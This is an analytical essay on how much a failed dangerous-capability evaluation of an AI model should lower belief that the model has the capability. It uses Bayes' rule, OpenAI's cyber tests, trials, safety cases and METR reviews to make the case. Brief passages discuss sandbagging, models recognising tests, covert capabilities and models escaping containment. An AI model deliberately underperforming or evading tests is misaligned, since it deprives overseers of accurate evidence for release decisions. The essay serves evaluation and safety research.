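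To test for this, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the source code of widely used, well-protected programs and VulnLMP, a set-up that lets a model pursue many lines of research in parallel for days. OpenAI named the browsers Chromium and Firefox among the targets when it discussed the model's hacking ability. Sol found bugs and turned some of them into building blocks for an attack, but it never produced a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI used the result to "rule out" the Critical level.

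Applying the formula takes more inputs than OpenAI published:

| Input | Does OpenAI supply it? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "capable" | Yes | The Critical threshold |
| Result | Yes | No complete working exploit |
| Number of runs and computing budget | Only in words ("high") | Not used separately |
| False-positive rate f | No | 0, assumed |
| Sensitivity s | No | 0.5, assumed |
| Prior π | No | 20%, assumed |

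Assuming no false positives is reasonable, because OpenAI's graders treated crashes only as leads and required reproducible proof of a security impact. The sensitivity is much harder to choose. Kaur observes that developers routinely build reference models as positive controls but almost never report how often a procedure succeeds on them, and argues that they should publish this rate.

The 20% prior could come from an earlier test of the previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran VulnLMP on that model in April and reported a null result in nearly the same words. If GPT-5.5 started with a 10% chance of being Critical, a null result with s at 0.5 would have lowered that chance to about 5%. Adding a 15% chance that Sol gained the capability gives about 20%.

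The posterior is then 0.2 × 0.5/(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or 11%. Under these assumptions, the test nearly halved the probability that Sol was Critical. If "rule out" means a posterior of 1%, the test would have needed a sensitivity of 96%. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI describes the same result as "evidence against classifying it as Critical", which fits this calculation better than "rule out" does.

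OpenAI gave its smaller models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, the same classification as Sol without a VulnLMP result for either, because they did worse than Sol on simpler hacking tests. If that ranking also holds for the dangerous skill, neither can be more likely than Sol to be Critical, but their probabilities depend on the same unmeasured sensitivity as Sol's.

Two considerations suggest that the sensitivity was higher than 0.5. First, the threshold requires attacks on many systems, and a model capable of that should manage at least one complete exploit against one of the targets, which would have been enough to break the null result. Second, the VulnLMP campaigns ran for several days, which seems to have been long enough for a strong model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later model that OpenAI did classify as Critical. Without expert guidance, Astra took 29 hours to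 build a working exploit for a browser version that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

However, a model that barely qualified might need better tools or a larger budget than Astra did. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on what a model can do, since further training, longer runs or different software could elicit more capability.

A test can also miss an ability because of the target chosen. In AISI's tests, Sol completed the 32-step corporate range in 7 of 10 attempts but never finished another range, "Doing Life", which OpenAI describes as similar in difficulty overall despite stronger defences. If testers had used only Doing Life to find out whether Sol could take over a small corporate network, they would have recorded a null result even though it could. VulnLMP uses several targets, which gives some protection against this.

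Sol's partial progress also matters. It included turning one bug into a controlled building block for an attack, where GPT-5.5 had only made the program crash. The formula treats every failure alike, but a capable model that fails is more likely than an incapable one to leave working building blocks behind. Suppose that 90% of capable models that failed would have got this far, compared with 50% of incapable ones. The likelihood ratio of the whole result is then (0.5 × 0.9)/0.5, or 0.9, and the posterior is 18%, hardly below the prior. These percentages are invented, but they show that partial progress can remove most of the reassurance from a failure.

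Less than two weeks after the system card, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described how Sol and a stronger unreleased model together exploited at least three unknown flaws, although this can't show what Sol could have done alone. OpenAI also reports that Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 new challenges, most of them involving unknown flaws, while Sol succeeded on one. This large gap suggests that Sol failed in July mostly because it lacked the ability.

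Astra would also have been a natural positive control for VulnLMP, but OpenAI retired that test in favour of other benchmarks and expert-led tests, so Astra's classification does not show how sensitive VulnLMP was. If VulnLMP had detected Astra's ability, the null results for Sol and GPT-5.5 would have become somewhat more convincing, and if it had missed that ability, they would have become much less convincing.

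### A trial with a known sensitivity

Researchers usually calculate the sensitivity, or statistical power, of trials with human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives full results for the 153-participant laboratory trial that CSIS cited. Novices spent eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

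Hong and colleagues planned the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting roughly a tripling of the odds of completion, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would finish. Far fewer did, so by their later calculation the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

Here, "capable" means that the models triple a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, and the alternative is that they make no difference. The prior and the false-positive rate are both assumptions, set at 50% and the conventional 5%. The planned sensitivity would have given a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95 and a posterior of about 10%. The recalculated sensitivity gives a ratio of 0.27/0.95, or 0.28, and a posterior of 22%. If "capable" instead means doubling the odds, the posterior is 40%, so the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence against a moderate effect.

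The actual counts are more informative than the lack of a significant difference. Nine people completed the core tasks. The chance that exactly four of them would be in the group with AI models is 25% if the models make no difference and 4% if they triple the odds of completion. The likelihood ratio for a tripling is therefore about 0.16, and its posterior falls to 14%. The posterior for a doubling falls to 30%.

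Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This also makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. These probabilities apply to novices with four hours of training in using AI. Forty per cent of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for them to analyse, so more skilled users might have benefited more from the same models.

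## What if the prior or the sensitivity is itself uncertain?

In the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, the prior and the sensitivity were both assumptions. An evaluator who can't settle on one value for either can still use Bayes' rule by giving each possible value a probability.

### Averaging the miss rate

A good chance that a test is highly sensitive isn't enough to make its null result strong evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks a test's sensitivity is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.1, perhaps because nobody has checked whether the agent program can open the task's files. The miss rate is then equally likely to be 5% or 90%, and the average is 47.5%. If there are no false positives, this average is the likelihood ratio of a null result, so a 50% prior that the model has the capability falls to 32%. If the evaluator were sure that the sensitivity was 0.95, the same prior would fall to 5%.

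| Probability that the sensitivity is 0.95, not 0.1 | Average miss rate | Posterior from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 32% |
| 80% | 22% | 18% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 12% |
| 99% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 4.8% |

Even when the evaluator is 90% sure that the test is excellent, two-thirds of the average miss rate comes from the 10% chance that it is poor.

Winkler and Smith (2004), in *On Uncertainty in Medical Testing*, prove that an evaluator can use the same shortcut for all three inputs, putting the expected values of π, s and f into the usual formula, provided that uncertainty about the prior is independent of uncertainty about the test. For example, if π is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the evaluator can use 0.5.

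The independence condition may well fail for AI models. A new kind of model might be both more likely to have a capability and harder to test for it. If a π of 0.8 always goes with a sensitivity of 0.1, and a π of 0.2 with a sensitivity of 0.95, the posterior is 42% instead of the 32% under independence. With the opposite pairing, it is 18%.

A poor test produces more null results than an excellent one, so a null result makes it more likely that the test is poor. Calculating a posterior for each possible sensitivity and then averaging the posteriors with their original equal weights ignores this. In the first example it gives 26%, the average of 5% and 47%, which is too low. Winkler and Smith show how large this error can be, using the case of Smith's daughter, who tested positive as a baby in a screening programme. Averaging the posteriors in this way would have put the probability that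 she had the disorder at 14%, when the correct figure was 5%.

A second test of the same kind also adds less evidence than the average miss rate suggests. Two excellent tests in a row would miss 0.25% of capable models and two poor ones would miss 81%, so the average for the pair is 41%, compared with 23% from squaring the average single-test miss rate of 47.5%. The second null result therefore lowers the posterior from 32% to 29%, rather than to 18%.

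### Judging the model and the test together

A null result is evidence about the test as well as the model, so an evaluator can update beliefs about both at once. Suppose that a sound test misses 5% of capable models, a faulty one misses 90%, and the test is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Neither produces false positives. The table shows 2,000 evaluations, half of them with a faulty test, for two priors.

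| Source of the null result | Prior of 80% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Capable model, sound test | 40 | 5 |
| Capable model, faulty test | 720 | 90 |
| Incapable model, sound test | 200 | 900 |
| Incapable model, faulty test | 200 | 900 |
| All null results | 1,160 | 1,895 |
| Share from capable models | 66% | 5% |
| Share from faulty tests | 79% | 52% |

If the evaluator's prior that the model is capable is 10%, a null result is expected and barely changes the probability that the test is faulty. If the prior is 80%, a null result raises the probability of a fault from 50% to 79% and lowers the probability that the model is capable only to 66%. An evaluator who assumed the test was sound would have lowered the probability that the model is capable to 17%.

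An unexpected failure is therefore partly evidence against the test. A null result multiplies the odds of a fault by

(1 − π × sensitivity of the faulty test)/(1 − π × sensitivity of the sound test),

which is 3.8 at a prior of 80% and 1.1 at a prior of 10%.

Evaluators can use scaling trends to forecast whether a model should succeed, and so judge whether a failure is surprising. Redwood Research suggests watching for breaks in these trends as a sign of sandbagging, which, like a faulty test, can make a capable model appear to fail. A model that starts to hide its ability might struggle to underperform by exactly the amount that keeps the curve smooth. Redwood also suggests looking for unusual patterns of results, such as a model doing worse on easier problems than on harder ones. It cautions that many capabilities may not follow a predictable trend, in which case a break is little evidence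 of sandbagging.

The formula shows how much the caution matters. Suppose a forecast puts a model's time horizon two doublings above the danger threshold, and the model then fails a test that has a 50% chance of a fault. If the forecast error is one doubling, the prior is 98% and the failure raises the probability of a fault to 93%. If the error is four doublings, the prior is 69% and the probability of a fault rises to 73%.

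Repeated failures on software benchmarks have revealed faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of the audited problems, the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of all the problems were invalid. The two counts used different criteria, and OpenAI's implies that at least 16% of the whole set is faulty. Even so, a problem that strong models kept failing was clearly much more likely than most to be faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a similar review of SWE-Bench Pro. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped that test for the opposite fault, because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

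The quickest way to find out whether the test or the model is to blame is to put a positive control through the same set-up, since its result is evidence only about the test. In the example, a control that fails raises the probability of a fault from 50% to 95%, and one that passes lowers it to about 10%. After a single pass, the model with the prior of 80% that failed has a 34% chance of being capable instead of 66%. (An honest control is no help with sandbagging.)

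Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, call this calibration, and give the example of checking an archaeological dating technique on objects with their dates carved into them. They analyse an instrument that is either fully reliable or no better than random, and find that a second favourable report can leave a hypothesis less probable than it was after the first. This happens when the instrument was initially doubtful, tends to give favourable reports if it is unreliable, and is checking for something that is only slightly more likely if the hypothesis is true.

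The same thing can happen with null results. Suppose that 90% of capable models and 60% of incapable ones pass an easy test, but there is a 50% chance that the set-up is broken and fails every model. Starting from 50%, one null result lowers the probability that the model is capable to 44%. A null result on a second easy test with different tasks and the same set-up raises it to 47%, and a third raises it to 48%. With a working set-up, almost any model should have passed at least one of the three tests, so the failures are mostly evidence that the set-up is broken, and the probability moves back toward the original 50%.

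Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found a related effect when they combined software testing with a formal proof that the software meets its specification. In one of their examples, the remaining doubt was 12% with the proof alone, 7.4% with testing alone and 6.2% with both. But when an error in the specification was very likely to have caused an error in grading the tests, adding the proof slightly increased the doubt. This happened because they assumed that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. A successful proof therefore made a wrong specification, and so faulty grading, a little more likely. They take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce this effect.

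### The search for Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. Investigators determined that it must have crashed within 40 nautical miles of its last reported position. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon that should have emitted sound underwater, but two ships listened for 31 days, covering the planned route thoroughly, and heard nothing. Sonar searches of other areas in 2009 and 2010 also failed. The French accident investigation bureau then asked a team of analysts to calculate where the wreck was most likely to be, given all the failed searches.

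In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) gave the search ships' sensors a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. They chose no higher figure because estimates based on manufacturers' specifications tend to be optimistic. Data from earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships would have had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons were mounted so close together that they survived or failed together, the chance was 72%. The researchers gave the second case three times the weight of the first and arrived at 77%. In the terms used for AI models, the miss rate was 0.23. They multiplied the probability of every location within range of the ships by 0.23, then rescaled the map so that its probabilities summed to 1.

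They were more sceptical about the surface search, in which aircraft and ships had looked for almost six days before finding any debris. Such a long failure seemed implausible if the search had been working as reported, so they assumed a 70% chance that it had been ineffective for some unknown reason. This made the assumed miss rate at least 0.7 everywhere, however thoroughly the crews had covered an area.

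The analysts doubted the beacons, so they drew a second map that assumed both had failed. This restored the probability of the areas where the ships had listened. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after one week, in a high-probability area of the second map and well within range of the ships' tracks. A recovered beacon produced no signal when investigators connected it to a fully charged battery.

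Stone and colleagues write that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and of the wreck's location jointly. Their figures imply a 16% chance that both beacons failed. For a simplified example of what the joint calculation would have added, suppose the ships listened for the beacons in an area that held half of the probability on the map, and sonar with a 90% chance of detecting a wreck later covered the other half.

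| Stage | Wreck is where the ships listened | Both beacons failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 50% | 16% |
| After the ships hear nothing | 19% | 26% |
| After sonar finds nothing elsewhere | 70% | 53% |

The sonar never went near the area where the ships had listened, but because it found nothing elsewhere, that area is now the best place to look, and beacon failure is more likely than not.

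Each failed search for the aircraft made it more likely that an earlier search had missed it, because the aircraft was certainly somewhere inside the circle. A failed attempt to elicit a capability from an AI model may instead mean that the model lacks it.

### Ranges instead of single values

An evaluator who doesn't want to give probabilities to different values of π and s can state a range for each and calculate the lowest and highest posteriors. If π is between 0.2 and 0.6 and s is between 0.3 and 0.8, these are the four extreme cases after a null result:

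| | s = 0.3 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| π = 0.2 | 15% | 5% |
| π = 0.6 | 51% | 23% |

The posterior is therefore between 5% and 51%. This range is wide, but it still rules out some claims, such as that the probability is below 1%.

Going from the lowest prior to the highest multiplies the posterior odds by 6, while going from the highest sensitivity to the lowest multiplies them by 3.5. In this case, a better estimate of the prior would therefore narrow the range of posterior odds more than a better measurement of the test's sensitivity.

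Winkler and Smith discuss an imaginary patient who asks for such a range after a positive test, because its width might affect decisions about further tests or treatment. The 95% interval for the patient's probability of disease runs from 43% to 89%, and putting expected values into the formula gives 68%. They regard the single figure as the patient's probability and use the interval to check how sensitive a decision is to the inputs.

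### Reasoning from the worst case

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor, often want only the pessimistic end of the range, and use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to get it. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence can support, instead of a full prior distribution. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest confidence in the software after testing.

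*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which an assessor is 75% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to know whether it fails at most once in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with that confidence puts 75% on a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 and 25% on a rate just above one in 10,000. A long run of tests without a software failure corresponds to a null result in elicitation, since both are searches for something bad that find nothing.

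If the tests are independent, every clean one raises the assessor's confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that if the assessor allows any chance at all that results tend to repeat from one test to the next, worst-case confidence rises at first, peaks and then falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate. The table applies their model to the example, with an illustrative 5% doubt about independence.

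| Clean tests | Worst-case confidence, independence certain | Worst-case confidence, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 9% |

The fall happens because a long enough clean record suggests that the test results are correlated. A program that fails once in 100,000 uses has less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests. If the results are perfectly correlated, a program that passes the first test passes them all, so even one that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses would almost certainly have a clean record. Salako and Zhao suggest that results could be correlated in practice because the tests are all easy or because the checker judging the results misses failures.

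This could affect claims about AI models' harm rates even on fairly small tests. Suppose an evaluator is 75% confident that a model's harm rate is at most 0.1%, wants to show that it is at most 1%, and again has a 5% doubt about independence. Worst-case confidence in the 1% bound peaks at around 360 clean prompts. It is still 90% after 520, the size of AdvBench, but falls to 65% after 2,100.

These figures don't mean that a sensible evaluator should prefer the smaller test. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst-case prior doesn't represent what the assessor believes, and that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. A fall in worst-case confidence shows that the stated beliefs are too weak to exclude a bad explanation for the clean record.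 The evaluator then needs other evidence that the prompts are hard enough and that the graders recognise harm. According to Salako and Zhao, a few software failures during testing can help, because they show that the results aren't perfectly correlated.

The reversal doesn't happen if the software may be free of faults. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor's protection system has no faults. With a 5% doubt about independence, worst-case confidence keeps rising with more clean tests but levels off at 93%. A model that lacks a capability is like the faultless system, because it never succeeds however often the testers try. So when the question is whether a model has a capability, doubt about independence limits how much repeated failures can reassure testers, just as a set-up that can't bring out the ability does.

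### Are the numbers invented?

All of these methods still need inputs that somebody has to choose. Baron (1994), in *Uncertainty in Bayes*, raised this problem for medicine, where small changes in the prior or in a test's error rates can greatly change the result. Winkler and Smith report Baron's conclusion that the calculated probabilities may not be useful for individual patients. The objection is stronger for AI models, because doctors can at least base their inputs on counts of past patients. Readers may remember that a model had "an 11% chance" of being dangerous and forget that the sensitivity used to calculate it was a guess. An evaluator who wants a particular answer can also choose inputs that produce it.

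Using ranges doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody has to choose the endpoints. If the highest plausible prior in the earlier example had been 0.8 instead of 0.6, the top of the posterior range would have been 74% instead of 51%.

The usual reply is that a verdict in words depends on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. Suppose a developer writes that a model is "very unlikely" to have a capability, and means a probability of at most 5%. If the prior was 20%, the developer is assuming a sensitivity of at least 79%. If the prior was 50%, the assumed sensitivity is at least 95%. Stating the prior and sensitivity lets readers dispute them, which is hard to do when the developer writes only "very unlikely". Winkler and Smith make a similar reply to Baron. They argue that uncertainty about a test is a reason to think harder about what is known, and say that modelling that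 uncertainty made them more confident in their answer about Smith's daughter.

The reply is a convincing defence of doing the calculation, but a much less convincing defence of publishing one posterior without its inputs. It also doesn't solve the problem that evaluators seldom learn whether a model that failed was capable, so they have few chances to discover that their guesses are consistently too high or too low. Searchers, by contrast, eventually found Flight 447 and could compare its position with the maps.

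Stone and colleagues argue that subjective probabilities are justified because a search like theirs happens only once. Nobody can repeat the crash a thousand times and record where the aircraft lands, so without judgement they would have had no probability at all. Their 80% estimate for beacon survival proved too optimistic, but they had written it down, so they knew which figure to change when they began to doubt the beacons.

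## How strong must a failed elicitation be to support a release decision?

A null result nearly always leaves some chance that the model has the dangerous capability. Whether that chance is small enough for release depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Releasing a dangerous model could cause severe harm, while holding back a harmless one wastes time and money and denies people its benefits.

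### The decision rule

Kaur derives a threshold from the ratio of these two costs. Let a needless delay cost 1 unit and the release of a capable model cost L units. If q is the posterior probability that the model is capable, releasing it has an expected cost of qL. Holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − q, because the delay is needless only if the model is not capable. Release is no worse than delay when

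qL ≤ 1 − q,

which means that the posterior odds, q/(1 − q), are at most 1/L. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so release requires

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds).

If releasing a capable model costs 100 times as much as a needless delay, and the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio can be at most 0.01. A test with no false positives would then have to detect 99% of capable models, which is almost exactly the standard for a 1% posterior. Other priors and cost ratios give these limits:

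| Prior | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 80% | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |

A limit above 1 means that the developer could release the model without testing it, because the prior odds are already low enough.

For harm rates, Kaur converts the limit into a number of prompts. With L at 100, even prior odds, and an acceptable rate half the worrying rate, a clean result needs 915 prompts if the worrying rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

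The rule also works in reverse, because a decision to release implies an upper limit on L. In the earlier calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used assumed inputs, the posterior was 11%, or odds of 1 to 8. Releasing Sol without precautions on that basis would make sense only if releasing a Critical model cost at most eight times as much as a needless delay. For the leading model with a posterior of 37.5%, L could be at most 1.7. (OpenAI did put cyber safeguards on Sol, which changes the calculation.)

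Somebody has to choose L, and developers have a reason to choose a low one. A delay hurts mostly them, while much of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on other people. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks give no figure that outsiders could check and often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so a reader can't work out what posterior would be low enough. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies wrote down, and a company may apply a stricter standard in practice.

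### Safeguards, monitoring and further tests

The rule allows only two choices, but a developer can also release a model with safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. Suppose L is 100 again, and the safeguards prevent 95% of the harm but cause a loss 5% as large as that of a needless delay. The table gives the expected loss from each choice, with the loss from one needless delay as the unit.

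| Posterior | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 11% | 11.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 30.00 | 1.55 | 0.70 |

Releasing with safeguards has the lowest expected loss for any posterior between about 0.05% and 16%. Safeguards that add little loss therefore let a developer release a model that the simple rule would hold back, but they also make the evidential standard for releasing a model without safeguards about 19 times stricter.

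These figures depend on the safeguards working as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in Anthropic's use of the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon. If the safeguards in the example failed to run on a tenth of use, and that tenth was as risky as the rest, they would prevent 85.5% of the harm instead of 95%. The highest posterior at which releasing with safeguards is better than holding back would then fall from 16% to 6%.

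Monitoring can lower L by letting a developer notice misuse early and withdraw the model. It helps much less if the weights are public, because people who have downloaded them can keep using the model. Experience after release also provides evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it considered several of the supporting claims weak but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This absence of incidents is another null result, but it comes too late to inform the original release decision, and its strength depends on how quickly a dangerous model would have caused an incident that somebody noticed.

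A further test before the decision is worth running only if its result could change that decision. If the posterior is 5% and L is 100, then under the simple rule the developer should hold the model back, at an expected loss of 0.95. If a second, independent test with a sensitivity of 0.9 found nothing, the posterior would fall to 0.5% and the developer could release the model. The expected loss with this test is 0.5, which is the 0.5% chance that the model is capable and the test misses it, multiplied by L. The second test is therefore worth up to 0.45 of a needless delay. With a sensitivity of 0.5, a null result would lower the posterior only to 2.6%, so the developer would still hold the model back and the test would have no value for this decision.

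Some harms can also happen before release. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that developers now accept that a model may be unsafe even to create, since someone could steal it or it could escape containment. The same rule can govern decisions to keep training a model or to use it internally, but these decisions come earlier and the potential losses are different.

### Ruling a capability out or assuming it is present

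Developers commonly declare a capability ruled out when their tests fail to find it, as OpenAI did in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other practice is to assume that the capability is present unless there is strong evidence that it is absent. Anthropic did this for biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because the model might have dangerous abilities. It did not apply those safeguards to the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which it placed below its threshold.

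Anthropic still puts strong biological safeguards on its models. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the safeguards exist "because we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). These trials compare what people can do with and without a model. Amodei added that the company had also seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

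Assuming that the model has the capability is sensible when the precaution is easy to take. In the example with safeguards, a developer starting from even odds would need a likelihood ratio of about 0.0005 to justify leaving the safeguards off, and no test described so far comes close. The same policy is far more burdensome when the precaution is to stop developing the model. According to Mowshowitz, the critic Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework had dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

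For the most serious risks, the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability may be only one part of a longer argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and others concern the models' aims and the company's safeguards. The report lists as limitations that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger, and that the models may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Either would mean that the tests miss more than the company assumes. Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

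Company reports from 2025 often gave test scores without explaining why those scores showed that a capability was absent. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four tests OpenAI reported, but the company didn't say what result would have shown that the model could give such help. Google DeepMind supported a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests and no human scores for comparison.

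There was also reason to doubt the companies' elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, but METR had already obtained 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its own AI research test, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. The models may still have lacked the dangerous capabilities, as the companies concluded, but a reader who saw only the lower scores could not have told how far they understated the models' abilities.

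### METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims

METR published the most detailed outside assessments of such arguments in 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the conclusion of Anthropic's August report that the risk from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

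A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities soon becomes outdated. Time horizons double every 3.6 months by METR's figures, so an argument that was sound in July may be doubtful by the end of the year.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their own review methods would have detected a higher risk. A review that finds no serious problem is also a null result, and it is weak evidence if the review would probably have missed the problem. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

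METR's assessments of whether Claude models could automate AI research show that a test may contribute little to the final judgement. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the results could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for leading projects lasting several weeks, based on the trend in earlier models' abilities, mistakes it saw the model make and a little information from Anthropic. In Bayesian terms, the trend supplied a low prior and the tests moved it only slightly. This is a legitimate way to reach a low posterior, but that posterior is only as reliable as the forecast based on the trend.

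When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Any flaws in a developer's elicitation also affect an outside assessment that uses the developer's scores, so the assessment's agreement with the developer adds less evidence than an independent test would.

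METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, they disagreed about a lower bar, an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

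Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. A developer with such a policy can act on a high prior without waiting for a test to show the capability.

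### Confidence in a chain of claims

A null result supports only some of the claims in an argument for release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies an inability argument about hacking, which holds that a system is safe to deploy because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. The argument's main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This depends on the claims that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

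One small fragment of the argument has seven parts. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a developer would have to be 99.3% confident in each part. Two methods of calculation give nearly the same answer. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.993^7, or 95.2%. Adding the doubts gives 7 × 0.7%, or 4.9%, which leaves 95.1%.

| Confidence in each of seven parts | Confidence in the whole, by multiplying |
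|---|---|
| 90% | 48% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 99% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% |
| 99.86% | 99% |

An L of 100 requires about 99% confidence that the model is safe to release. If the argument for safety has seven equally doubtful parts, each part needs about 99.86% confidence. A null result that lowered the probability of the capability to 1% would give only 99% confidence in its part of the argument, which is not enough.

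Barrett and colleagues caution that their figures assume independent parts that must all be true. If the same mistake would undermine several parts, multiplying their probabilities understates overall confidence. Adding up the doubts about each part and subtracting the total from 100% gives a lower limit on confidence, whether or not the parts are independent. Confidence could also be higher if either of two independent arguments was enough to establish the claim. If each had a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 99%.

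A developer could also make a weaker claim and be more confident in it. It could claim that the chance of damage above a stated amount is at most a stated percentage, rather than that the model poses no unacceptable risk. But the percentage would then have to be low enough to justify release.

Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find probabilities as high as 99.3% very difficult to reach, especially for judgements about the future. For their own estimates, they had language models play the experts in a variation of the Delphi method, which combines several experts' judgements. They argue that this makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. They conclude that putting numbers on confidence is difficult but that trying to do so can improve the argument.

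Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions behind the inference from a failed test to a safe model. Evaluators must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. The proxy tasks must be necessary steps, so that a model that fails them can't do the dangerous task by another route. The elicitation must have been adequate. As in their other paper, they are more hopeful about tests for human misuse than about tests for a model acting by itself. For the latter, they see no clear way to justify the last two assumptions, partly because the model might take a route that no human would think of.

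They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and that outside experts review the justifications. If the assumptions do not hold "with very high probability" for a high-risk system, development should stop.

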